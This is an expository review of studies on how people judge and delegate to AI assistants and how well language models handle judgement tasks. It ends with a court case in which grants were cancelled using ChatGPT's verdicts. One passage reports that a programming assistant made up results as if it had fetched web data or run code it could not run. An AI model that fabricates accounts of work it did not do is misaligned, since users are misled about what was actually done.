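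They then asked 911 people to solve some of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But the estimates were wrong for the problems people found easiest, where they averaged about 90%, and for the hardest, where they averaged 65%. The user who expects the same accuracy on grammar as on citations is likewise right on average but wrong about each task.

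Difficulty for humans explained only about 12% of the variation in participants' estimates about ChatGPT, compared with 39% when other participants made estimates about a randomly chosen person. In 43% of cases, participants said ChatGPT was certain to be right. Some of them may have thought of it as a calculator rather than a mathematician, so projecting human difficulty onto ChatGPT is probably one of several mental models that people use.

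Participants also revised their estimates after seeing how ChatGPT had done on another problem. As the model predicts, success raised their expectations more when the problem was hard, and failure lowered them more when it was easy. The difference between seeing the easiest and the hardest problems was roughly 13 percentage points after a success but only 5 after a failure.

The small effect of failures may help explain why Anthis and colleagues found so little sign of projection in their diagram experiment. The 2-cent gap in their participants' bids corresponds to about 4 percentage points of expected success, close to the 5 points in the maths experiment.

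### A human-like assistant and a "black box"

If people project because a system seems human, its makers have some influence over how much they do so. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by presenting the same AI in two ways. One group saw it as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and example answers that appeared as if being typed. The other group saw it as a "black box", with instructions that avoided any reference to humans.

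For each of 60 maths problems, half easy and half hard, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether the one they chose had succeeded. The success rates were the same as in the firm example above. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems of each type.

| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Share choosing it, "Morgan" | Share choosing it, "black box" |
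|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |

The human-like presentation more than doubled the share of people who gave the AI everything. Since the AI and its results were identical, this is good evidence that a product's presentation can cause people to delegate the wrong tasks.

However, the groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the difference between 34% and 15% is about 11 people. In an earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share of people who made the best choice was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The claim that the black box improved decisions therefore depends on the smaller sample.

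Mistakenly giving everything to the AI also lost participants only 1.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, while giving everything to people would have lost them 4.3. Even with "Morgan", most participants divided the work between people and the AI, which the model predicts someone who projects fully would never do in the long run. Feedback on 60 problems seems to have been enough for most people to learn where the AI was better, but users of a real assistant rarely get such clear feedback.

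### Odd mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Projection can also put people off a system that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that matches parents' questions to a stock of answers that people have checked. When Dewey fails, it has usually misunderstood the question and given a good answer to a different one.

Some of these misunderstandings look stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but it is much easier to imagine a person giving the first. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which other parents had rated both answers equally unhelpful but one misunderstanding more reasonable.

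In one experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw three helpful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two unhelpful ones. Half the parents, chosen at random, saw unhelpful answers that misunderstood the question in a reasonable way, and the other half saw unreasonable misunderstandings. The unreasonable ones lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable misunderstandings asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15).

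These parents were offered a free service whose errors were equally useless in both groups, so they were responding to how human the errors seemed. The experiment is therefore unusually direct evidence that an inference people make for themselves can change what they use. It is less clear that the parents were wrong to make this inference. Users rated Dewey's answers highly overall, but someone who has seen only five conversations can't know that. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because relying on what one knows about people may be sensible when one knows little about a machine. Learning about each task separately would avoid the false inferences but could take much longer.

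### How slowly beliefs change

Many people now use one assistant for very different tasks, so how it does on one task can affect what they expect of it on another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

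Participants partly carried over their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in their estimate at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for the earlier estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference to the starting estimate.

Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Success on one task is often some evidence of how well an AI will do on another, particularly when the same system does both. If the participants made a mistake, it was carrying over too much between tasks on which the AI's accuracy was largely unrelated.

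Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The benchmark here is the *Beta-Binomial model*, which treats a person's initial belief as if it came from a number of imaginary past trials. If *m* is the current belief, *n* the number of imaginary trials and *t* the number of real trials so far, including the latest, then the belief should change by

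(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. The AI's first answer is wrong. The belief should change by (0 − 0.8) / (10 + 1), a fall of 7.3 points to 72.7%. Biswas and colleagues estimated that people made 52% of the required change, which would take this person only to 76.2%. If the AI then got three of its first ten answers right, the two beliefs would develop as follows:

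| | At the start | After one wrong answer | After ten answers, three of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 80% | 72.7% | 55% |
| 52% of each update | 80% | 76.2% | 67% |

The AI's true accuracy is 30%, so after ten answers the slower person is still 37 points too optimistic. Slow updating accounts for 12 of those points, and the other 25 would remain even with perfect updating because the initial belief was wrong and firmly held. The initial belief can therefore matter more than how well a user learns if they see only a few answers.

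That initial belief varied with personality. Before seeing any answers, participants gave estimates 8.4 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also expected it to be more accurate. But Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. Both findings can be true, because someone may expect a system to be accurate without being keen to use it.

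### Machines, tools and companions

The public also hears very different accounts of what AI systems are. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three short videos that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch one video or none, then asked them how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

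A video of under five minutes can evidently change what people think a language model is. People who had seen the companion video rated the models' capacities at an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They attributed more cognitive and emotional capacities to the models, but no more physical ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again in a second study of 604 people nine months later.

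But people who had watched the companion video trusted the models' output least, at 4.31 out of 7, while those who had watched the tool video trusted it most, at 4.77. Believing that a system has something like a mind is apparently different from trusting its output.

The second study also measured reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious assistant called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

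The machine video's one effect was to lower agreement with Theta's inconsistent responses. Participants overall agreed with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of inconsistent ones, but those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent ones. The video may have made them more alert to contradictions, although the contradictions themselves lowered agreement several times as much.

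Chen and colleagues' findings need not contradict those of Dreyfuss and Raux, whose human-like presentation did change what people handed over, because the two experiments measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux used two types of task, and "Morgan" seems to have led people to generalize from one to the other. Theta answered only one type of question, so Chen and colleagues' experiment would have missed this effect. Participants also read each of Theta's responses before giving their own answer, so the experiment tested consultation rather than delegation.

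*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that how an AI is described changes people's attitudes toward it. In experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as sentient increased moral concern for it more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous had the larger effect on how threatening it seemed. The experiments did not measure which tasks people would give the AI.

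### Misconceptions in real use

Conversation logs can show what people expect of a product when no experimenter is prompting them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about Python for misconceptions, then checked 754 likely cases by hand. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free chat service that could not search the web, run code, produce images or remember earlier sessions.

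In 450 conversations, or about 4%, the user asked for something that assumed one of these missing abilities or a similar one. For example, some users pasted a web address and told the assistant to get data from it. The true share of users with such beliefs may be higher, because most mistaken beliefs leave no trace in a log. It may also be lower, because some users may have been testing what the assistant could do.

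These users could have brought their expectations from elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI had begun offering some paying customers a version of GPT-4 that could run code, so a request that made sense in one chat window could be impossible in another. But the service did little to correct these expectations. Only a minority of the conversations contained an explicit refusal. In others, the assistant gave a qualified answer or made up results as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest for those where results were easiest to make up. Schwartz had a similar experience with ChatGPT.

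Some of these beliefs would be true of many current assistants. Teaching people how a system works is also unlikely to be enough. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Half first watched a video on how to use it, and the others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

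People who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made them trust it too much. A simpler possibility is that only 10 of the 24 people in this group were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other, which might have affected how many mistakes they noticed. In a pilot with eight people, those who had seen the explanation accepted a smaller share of flawed suggestions. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it does not support the hope that they prevent misuse.

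### Delegating to save effort

A user can let an assistant do something tedious without holding a false belief. Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for using a tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied offloading in three experiments with 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

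People's predictions about what they would delegate to AI can be a poor guide to what they actually delegate. When participants could choose, they used AI for 47% of the tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted that they would use it for 33%. For five of the tasks, only about 2% of people had said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues compared the time people expected AI to save with the time it actually saved. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned people in another group to do the tasks with or without it.

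| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were roughly right about how long they would take on their own, but they took about twice as long with AI as they expected. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and most of the remaining time went to waiting for the answer and reading it. On the easier tasks, people with AI were about 10 seconds slower than those without it.

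AI reduced people's mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had predicted. Saving effort is therefore a real reason to delegate, but belief still helps explain delegation because people decide partly by how much effort they expect to save.

Yu and colleagues also found that using AI can change beliefs about it. In their third experiment, they randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two more. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. Some of this may be habit, but beliefs that are common among frequent users may still be partly a result of that use.

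All these tasks took less than five minutes, so there was little time to save. We can't tell from the results whether people also overestimate the savings on a report that would take them a week. But the results explain how someone could delegate too many small tasks while doing larger ones themselves, even though an assistant would help more with those.

### Delegating because others expect it

Some people keep using AI despite a low opinion of it. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked at an American research university. All but one used language models, although many worried about invented facts, loss of skill or what colleagues would think. They felt that they would fall behind people who used AI if they refused to.

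Viana and colleagues describe students' continued use of AI models as a cycle. A failure, such as an invented reference, makes a student aware of a *risk*. The student responds with *mitigation*, perhaps by checking every reference or no longer using the model for that task. The student then finds a *justification* for accepting the remaining risk, such as the time saved or the pressure to keep up. The next failure starts the cycle again. Students who had learned English as a foreign language had a further justification, because the models helped them compete with native speakers.

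These students' heavy use of the models does not show that they thought highly of them, which is a problem for any theory that treats use as a sign of trust. Pressure also complicates the overhang argument, because two people with the same opinion of a system may use it to very different extents if only one of them is under it.

The interviews cannot show how much the pressure mattered, since nobody knows what the students would have done without it. People may also cite competition to excuse something they find convenient. The interviewers asked about growing reliance and about moments when models made strange assumptions, which probably brought out more doubts than a neutral conversation would have. Even by the students' own account, though, belief mattered too. Pressure kept them using the models, while their experience of failures affected which tasks they handed over and how carefully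 they checked the results.

### How much belief explains

Biswas and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how closely delegation follows belief. They predicted each choice from the participant's latest estimate of the AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own ability. By their figures, if someone who was equally likely to delegate or not raised their estimate of the AI's accuracy by 40 points, their chance of delegating would rise from 50% to about 68%. If their confidence in themselves rose by 40 points instead, that chance would fall to about 35%.

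The effect is substantial, but much weaker than it would be if people only wanted the right answer. Such a person would delegate whenever they expected the AI to do better than they would, so a 40-point change would often take them from never delegating to always delegating. The estimate may even be too high, because Biswas and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random, and people who like using AI may both rate it more highly and delegate more.

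Belief therefore explains a good part of what people delegate, and effort, habit and pressure explain much of the rest. The most important belief seems to be about how well the system will do the task at hand. A general idea of what the system is, such as a companion or a machine, had little effect on reliance in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Such an idea probably matters most when people use it to judge, from one success or failure, how the system will do on other tasks, as they did with "Morgan" and Dewey.

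Both sides are partly right about where these beliefs come from. People compare machines with humans even when makers don't encourage it, but makers can strengthen the comparison, and their products can confirm beliefs users already hold. None of these studies measured how much users and makers each contribute.

These studies also mostly used tasks with answers that someone could check. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right, and even then their beliefs changed too slowly. A manager who asks an assistant for the most "qualified" applicant may never get such feedback. In the Beta-Binomial model, a person who observes no outcomes does not update, so the manager's initial beliefs about the assistant would not change.

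## How well generative models perform judgement tasks

People who get no feedback on a model's judgements must rely on others' tests of how well it judges. These tests give mixed results, partly because researchers disagree about what judging well means. Many tests compare a model's verdicts with experts'. But critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a model can reach an expert's verdict without evaluating anything, in which case agreement alone doesn't show that it judges well.

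Suppose a model picks applicants for interview and agrees with an experienced panel nine times out of ten. It might do this by favouring long CVs, if the firm's strongest applicants happen to write them. A test of *agreement* would not reveal the problem. A test of *stability* might, if padding a weak applicant's CV with irrelevant details led the model to choose that applicant. A test of *criteria* would identify length as what the model had relied on.

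Stability alone is weak evidence of good judgement, since a rule that always chose the first applicant in the alphabet would be perfectly stable. A model could also use sensible criteria but weigh them in a way no expert would accept.

### Similar ratings, different criteria

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared six models' reliability ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also ran an experiment in which the models and ordinary people followed the same steps of choosing criteria, retrieving content from a news site, and justifying a rating.

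Loru and colleagues found that the models' ratings agreed with the human ones but were consistently based on different criteria. They also found political asymmetries and signs of epistemia, with models tending to treat the way a text is written as if it showed how reliable the text is.

The evidence about criteria is weaker than the evidence about ratings. The researchers could observe which criteria a model selected and how it justified its rating, but neither necessarily produced the rating. A model might rate a famous newspaper based on what its training data contained about it, then generate a justification to fit. People also give reasons that had little to do with how they decided. Loru and colleagues rightly claim only that word associations and statistical patterns "could influence" the evaluations. The experiment therefore shows that models and people justify their ratings differently,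 but makes it only plausible that they also arrive at them differently.

A more direct test would change one feature of an article, such as its style, and keep the facts the same. If the rating changed, the style must have affected it.

### Moral verdicts and how the story is told

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on moral judgements. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that they needed more information.

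Another model rewrote the posts in ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 of these rewrites and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model judges the same post again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Surface details | A different time of day, or an extra irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
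| Point of view | The same story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Form of the instructions | Explanation before the verdict, instead of after it | 32.4% |

Editing surface details changed the models' verdicts only about as often as asking the same question again. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view. Adding a single sentence could also shift the blame. The models assigned more blame to narrators who wrote that most people thought they had overreacted, and often to those who insisted they had done nothing wrong.

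Some of these changes may matter to the verdict. A story told in the first person shows how the narrator sees the conflict, while a third-person version may read like a neutral report. People might also change their verdicts, but the experiment didn't have people judge the rewritten posts for comparison. The experiment gives users a reason to distrust a single verdict from a model, but it doesn't show that a friend's verdict would be steadier.

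The effect of the instructions is harder to justify, because the order in which a model gives its verdict and explanation has nothing to do with who was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva also let the models respond freely, as they would to an ordinary user, only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three ways of asking. The verdicts were probably more consistent than that figure suggests, because a model had to sort the free responses into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the response blamed the narrator.

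Repeating the question gives some warning of trouble. For 200 dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model 15 times and calculated the *normalised entropy* of its verdicts,

−(1 / ln 5) · Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. If one run in 15 differs from the rest it is about 0.15, close to the average for the least consistent model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04. Verdicts with higher entropy were more likely to change when someone rewrote the post, with a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed most easily.

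### When people disagree and models don't

A consistent verdict can also be a fault if it hides a real disagreement. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits, number of dependents, or some combination of these. Each model answered the full set 60 times, and the researchers compared its 840 answers with those people had given in an earlier study.

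People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 gave the less popular answer only twice in 840, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most varied of the models, gave it 52 times, or 6.2%. The models also rarely expressed indecision, for example by choosing to flip a coin, when they had the option.

This comparison is imperfect because the human figure measures disagreement between people, and one person who answered 60 times might be as consistent as a model. The concern arises when one model replaces many people. Suppose that 60% of doctors would give a kidney to patient A and 40% to patient B. If each case goes to a different doctor, patients like B get the kidney 40% of the time, but if every case goes to a model that follows the majority, they never get it.

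If 60% of doctors held one view and 40% held another, a model that always gave the majority view would agree with a randomly chosen doctor 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen doctors would agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A test of agreement would therefore make the model appear to be a better judge than the doctors because it had left out the minority view.

The models also sometimes disagreed with the majority. They mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred those with more. Dickerson and colleagues trained models on a small number of human decisions, which brought their choices and expressions of indecision closer to people's, although their indecision still did not fully match. The models' decisiveness therefore results at least partly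 from how developers train them. These were also simplified dilemmas and older models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current system would perform in a hospital.

### Estimating what ordinary people think

Some judgement tasks depend on what people think, which researchers can measure. In the American case *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a judge had to decide whether a reasonable person would take a television advertisement as a genuine offer of a fighter jet. She decided, without survey evidence, that no reasonable person would.

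*The Generative Reasonable Person* tests whether models could supply the missing evidence. It treats each new session with a model as a separate participant in an experiment and randomly assigns it one version of a scenario. Because no session has access to the others, the model cannot adjust its answers to make them consistent. Nearly 10,000 simulated decisions reproduced patterns from three published studies of ordinary people:

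- In judging negligence, models gave more weight to what people normally do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost.
- They thought that lies about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than other important lies, even when the other lies mattered more to the person deceived.
- They considered hidden fees in a contract more enforceable than fair.

These results are impressive because they differ from the doctrine in legal textbooks. The models were trained on many legal texts, and a model that only repeated doctrine would have answered incorrectly. On hidden fees, the models' answers were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite lawyers.

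The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and they overstated some effects and understated others. The kidney results also suggest that thousands of sessions with one model may reproduce the typical view but lose the range of opinion around it. That would be a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a tenth of customers would misunderstand a warning.

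Still, a rough estimate may be better than the alternatives. A mock jury can cost from a few thousand dollars to more than $50,000, which many litigants cannot afford, and a judge working alone has only intuition.

In *Judge AI*, GPT did worse than professional judges at deciding a case. A model that resembles people without legal experience could still simulate a jury well, even if it decides cases badly. The legal evidence therefore supports asking a model how the public would see a contract much more than it supports asking it for a ruling.

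### Choosing between research proposals

Expert judgement is harder to test when the experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four to each question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

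The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to the high 50s. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model is roughly 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

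The 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. Before the discussion and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time, so on a typical pair of proposals there was almost no shared expert opinion for a model to match. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so they might also have judged better with more time.

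Disagreement between experts also limits what any judge could score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

This equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the benchmark only 87% of the time. A model that matches it 60% of the time would pick the better proposal in about 64% of cases, compared with 87% for the researchers. On these assumptions, the gap between the best model and the researchers is wider than the gap in their raw scores. But the calculation assumes that one proposal is better, and some of the researchers' disagreements may have been about what research is for.

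### Why the models disagreed with the experts

Baig and colleagues found two causes. One was the order of the proposals. Swapping them moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering, found the same order effect in many of them. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders.

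The other cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they and the researchers had both been instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, right. That is well below chance, so the model was probably applying a different criterion consistently.

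Baig and colleagues checked this by removing the question, the suspected cue, and the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. The sample is tiny, but this change in verdicts is better evidence about the models' criteria than their own justifications.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with the directions that papers' authors had proposed. They treated the differences as preferences, not mistakes. Different models shared some of these preferences, so asking several models may produce a narrower range of views than asking several scientists.

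*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports weaker results for the models. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below papers published in 2026, especially on their chance of success. The AI proposals that shared no ideas with a human paper did worst. This suggests that models are often wrong when they depart from what scientists do, although experts may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

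### Judgement with measurable results

Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they chose well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the scores reflected the quality of the decisions more than the quality of the code. Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

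The score compares how much computing experts and models needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 hours on a graphics chip and the model used 20, the model would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Scores for leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

*TASTE* and *TasteVal* both test research judgement but report strikingly different results, and they differ in more than their scoring. In *TASTE*, a model judged each pair of projects without learning how either would turn out. In *TasteVal*, it received results after every experiment and could use them to choose the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems for their quick feedback and easily verified results. Part of the models' success may therefore come from learning quickly from results,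 which doesn't help someone who has to choose a five-year project today.

*TasteVal* also supplied the problems, whereas scientists have to decide which ones are worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) assessed study design and choice of question separately in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Comparing models with one leading scholar is a narrow and very demanding test. Similarly, research agents in *rTaste* (2026) were better at proposing small experiments than at judging their own proposals.

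### One success says little about the next task

Ren and colleagues give a reason not to trust models with neighbouring tasks just because they judge experiments well. Success on one of the study's prediction tasks carried over poorly to others, even between columns of the same table. The researchers could measure this because their tasks had correct answers, which most judgement tasks lack.

Ren and colleagues warn against trusting a simulated survey just because the model predicted answers that real people had already given. The warning also applies to simulated juries. A model that reproduces the results of three studies of negligence, consent and contracts could still fail on a fourth question, even one about contracts.

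Checking one model's answers against another's may not be much of a safeguard. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, and task difficulty didn't fully explain this. If two models have similar weak spots, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent experts.

The models also often ranked cases correctly while making every estimate too high or too low. A bank could use such a model to decide which loan applications to examine first, but if it rejected everyone with an estimated risk above 20%, it would reject too many applicants or too few.

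### Which judgement tasks the evidence favours delegating

The judgements best suited to generative models are those that someone can soon check and where a mistake does little harm. Choosing the next experiment in a series is one example, because a poor choice wastes a few hours of computing and the result helps in choosing the next experiment. *TasteVal* is good evidence that current models can outperform experts at some work of this kind.

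The evidence also supports using models to make a first estimate of what ordinary people would think when the alternative is one person's guess. If a lot depends on the answer, a small survey asking the same question would be a much better check than the model's record on other questions.

The evidence does not favour delegating contested moral verdicts, the allocation of scarce resources or the choice of research directions. No test has shown that a model's choices lead to better results, and giving every case to the same model would replace many views with one. People have not proved to be good at these tasks either. The safety researchers barely agreed with one another before they talked, and nobody has shown that people's moral verdicts would stay the same under the rewriting that changed the models' verdicts. Most of the moral experiments used older models, so current rates of changed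 verdicts may be lower, but the poor scores of newer models on *TASTE* are a reason not to assume so.

Clear cases are a partial exception. Models mostly agreed with people when two patients differed only in age or drinking, and a charity with thousands of grant applications might save a lot of time by having a model handle the obvious ones. To identify these, the charity could run each application through the model several times, change the order and wording, and send a person every case where the verdict changed. People would also need to check a sample of the stable verdicts, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for patients with fewer dependents was steady enough to pass the repeated runs.

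## Who has decided when a person adopts a model's verdict

Sending uncertain cases to a person keeps the judgement with people only if that person then judges them. When an official approves a model's verdict, the official's employer can call the decision human because a human signed it. Defenders can say that the official was free to refuse and will answer for the result, which is all that the argument from accountability requires. Critics reply that an official who approves whatever appears on the screen contributes nothing to the decision except a signature.

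The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a signature can make a person responsible for a decision without showing that the person thought about it. A manager who signs a contract without reading it, for example, has to honour it but has not judged whether its terms are fair. In 2026 an American judge had to deal with both issues in a case about cancelled research grants.

### The humanities grants

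The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds books, archives, museum projects and other work in the humanities. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how this happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

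An NEH grant normally goes through expert panels, staff recommendations and a council of private citizens before the agency's chair decides. Chairs follow the council more than 90% of the time and almost never withdraw a grant later. One official with about twenty years at the agency could remember only a couple of withdrawals, and his examples involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

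In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's executive office. Neither had previously worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

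Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave it the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

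Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in lists for Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation made clear that it had nothing to do with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

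### Responsibility without judgement

The government argued in court that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared its argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented citations, roughly Schwartz's position after *Mata v. Avianca*.

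McMahon also dismissed McDonald's signature as a "fig leaf". He could not overrule DOGE, and when lawyers questioned him he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. She therefore held people responsible for a verdict they had taken from a model, but did not accept that signing a decision meant having made it. These conclusions are consistent if the person who decides is the one who controls the outcome, which here was Fox and Cavanaugh rather than ChatGPT or McDonald.

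Control does not guarantee that anyone judged the individual grants. One of them funded a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT's answer was yes, followed by a sentence that restated the project without giving a reason, and the tag "#DEI". Fox had not read the application, and McDonald had not chosen the grant for cancellation. DOGE was fully responsible for the decision, yet apparently nobody had considered whether the project had anything to do with DEI. This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call epistemia, where plausible text stands in for an evaluation that never took place.

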